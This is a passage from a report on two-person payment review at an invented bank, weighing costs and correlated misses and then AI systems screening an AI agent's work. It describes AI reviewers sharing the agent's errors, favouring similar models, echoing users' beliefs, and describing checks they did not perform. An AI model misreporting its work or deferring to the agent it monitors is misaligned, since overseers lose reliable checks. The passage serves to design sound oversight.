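The table applies this to the invented bank, where m is 20% and one wrong release a day costs £4,000.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | £160 |
| 0.17 | 6.7% | 66% | £269 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | £480 |
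| 1 | 20% | None | £800 |

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. The bank's reviewers missed 5% of seeded errors with a changed account number but 50% of those where a fraudster had talked the customer into paying. Even if two reviewers are independent within each of the five types of error, the average of the five squared miss rates gives a 6.7% chance that both miss an error, as shown in the second row of the table. In the breast screening cohort described earlier, the first reader had also missed most of the cancers that the second reader missed.

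Knowing that somebody has already signed makes this worse. If the second approver trusts the signature and skips half the files, they catch only 40% of what the first approver missed, so 12% of wrong releases get past both. The first approver may also check less carefully, expecting the second to catch any mistake. Even approvers who read everything can share a misunderstanding, as they did at Citibank.

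The bank can hide the first decision until the second approver has made theirs. It can also give the two approvers different work. One might compare the invoice with past payments while the other telephones the customer on a number already on file. The call can reveal a fraud that reading alone would not, so dividing the work this way helps with hard cases as well as with misplaced trust.

The bank can measure the correlation by putting the same 200 seeded errors in both reviewers' queues. If each reviewer misses 40, they should both miss about eight of the same errors when ρ is 0 and 24 when it is 0.5. The bank can also test whether seeing a colleague's signature affects the second approver by showing it on half of the seeded errors and hiding it on the rest. If the second approver catches 80% of the errors when the signature is hidden but 60% when it is visible, the bank should hide the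 signatures.

### AI systems as reviewers

The Financial Stability Board's draft says that AI may become necessary to monitor other AI as firms use more of it. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are trying the same idea, which IOSCO, their international body, calls "AI as a judge".

The best argument for an AI reviewer is scale. The invented bank cannot afford to have people read all 20,000 daily replies before they go out. Suppose a second AI system screens each reply for a penny, catches 70% of the wrong ones, and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. People would then read only the 468 flagged replies a day.

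| Screening replies before they go out | Amount a day |
|---|---|
| AI screening of 20,000 replies | £200 |
| People reading 398 false alarms and 70 wrong replies | £1,404 |
| Harm prevented, if people catch 56 of the 70 | £2,240 |
| **Net gain** | **£636** |

Software also doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. About 15% of the flagged replies are wrong, compared with 0.5% of all replies, so people should find the errors more reliably. But if the software wrongly flagged more than about 3% of correct replies, reading the flagged replies would cost more than it saved.

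The main argument against AI reviewers is that they may share the agent's faults. A forged invoice that fools the agent may also fool another copy of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers.

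The 60% can't serve as ρ in the formula because it covers only questions both models got wrong and leaves out how often that happened. It does suggest that buying the screening software from another supplier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Models are also biased judges of work like their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and neither involved bank payments, so a bank can use them to judge the direction of the effect but not its size.

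MSP Advisory wants any AI reviewer to come from a different model family and, where possible, a different supplier, with different training data. It also recommends checks that use no language model, such as comparing figures with the source documents. Such checks are the cheapest way for a bank to get independent review. For example, a simple program can compare the account number on Mrs Hall's invoice with the one she paid in March and flag any change, however plausible the explanation for it.

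The consultancy cites 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that AI assistants may give answers that match a user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. An AI reviewer that reads the agent's confident summary first could adopt its conclusion. The bank should therefore give the reviewer the raw records without the agent's conclusion, as in a blind review by a person. The bank should also not accept the reviewer's written explanation as proof of what it checked, because a language model can describe steps it did not take.

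MSP Advisory also suggests tracking how often the AI reviewer disagrees with the agent, and treating too little disagreement as a failure of the reviewer. A low rate is a reasonable warning sign, but the disagreement rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the reviewer's objections were right.

The other danger is a new form of complacency. People may stop looking carefully at whatever the software has not flagged, as Skitka's students did. Suppose the bank adds AI screening to its payment approvals, the software flags 70% of wrong releases, and reviewers catch 90% of those.

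| Reviewers' detection rate on wrong releases without a flag | Wrong releases caught in total |
|---|---|
| 80%, as before | 63% + 24% = 87% |
| 50%, because they trust the software or the cases are harder | 63% + 15% = 78% |

Without the software, the reviewers caught 80%. In the second row, the bank has paid for an extra control and stops slightly fewer wrong payments. To break even, reviewers need to catch about 57% of the wrong releases that the software fails to flag.

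### A trial of an AI reviewer

The bank can settle most of this with a trial in two stages. First, it runs the AI reviewer on every payment for 100 days, while people keep approving payments without seeing its flags. Suppose there are about 100 wrong releases, and the people and the software each miss 20% of them. Both should miss about four of the same releases if their misses are independent, or 12 if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5. Customers' fraud reports will reveal most of these shared misses, though the bank has to wait for the late reports. The trial has to count the agent's real mistakes. Errors invented by staff could make the software look better than it is, because a model may easily spot a mistake that the agent would never make.

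In the second stage, reviewers see the flags on a random half of their cases. The bank seeds both halves with errors that the software is known to miss, and compares how many the reviewers catch with and without the flags. With 100 such errors in each half, a fall from 80% to 60% would be unlikely to be due to chance. If detection falls that far, the bank can keep the software for replies, where reviewers would otherwise check only a small sample, and leave it out of payment approvals. It can also show reviewers the flags only after they have decided, so that a flag can prompt a second look and reviewers don't check a case less carefully because it has no flag.

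The results apply only to the pair of models the bank tested. If a supplier switches the AI reviewer to the same model as the agent, the two may suddenly start making more similar errors, and the bank has to repeat the first stage.
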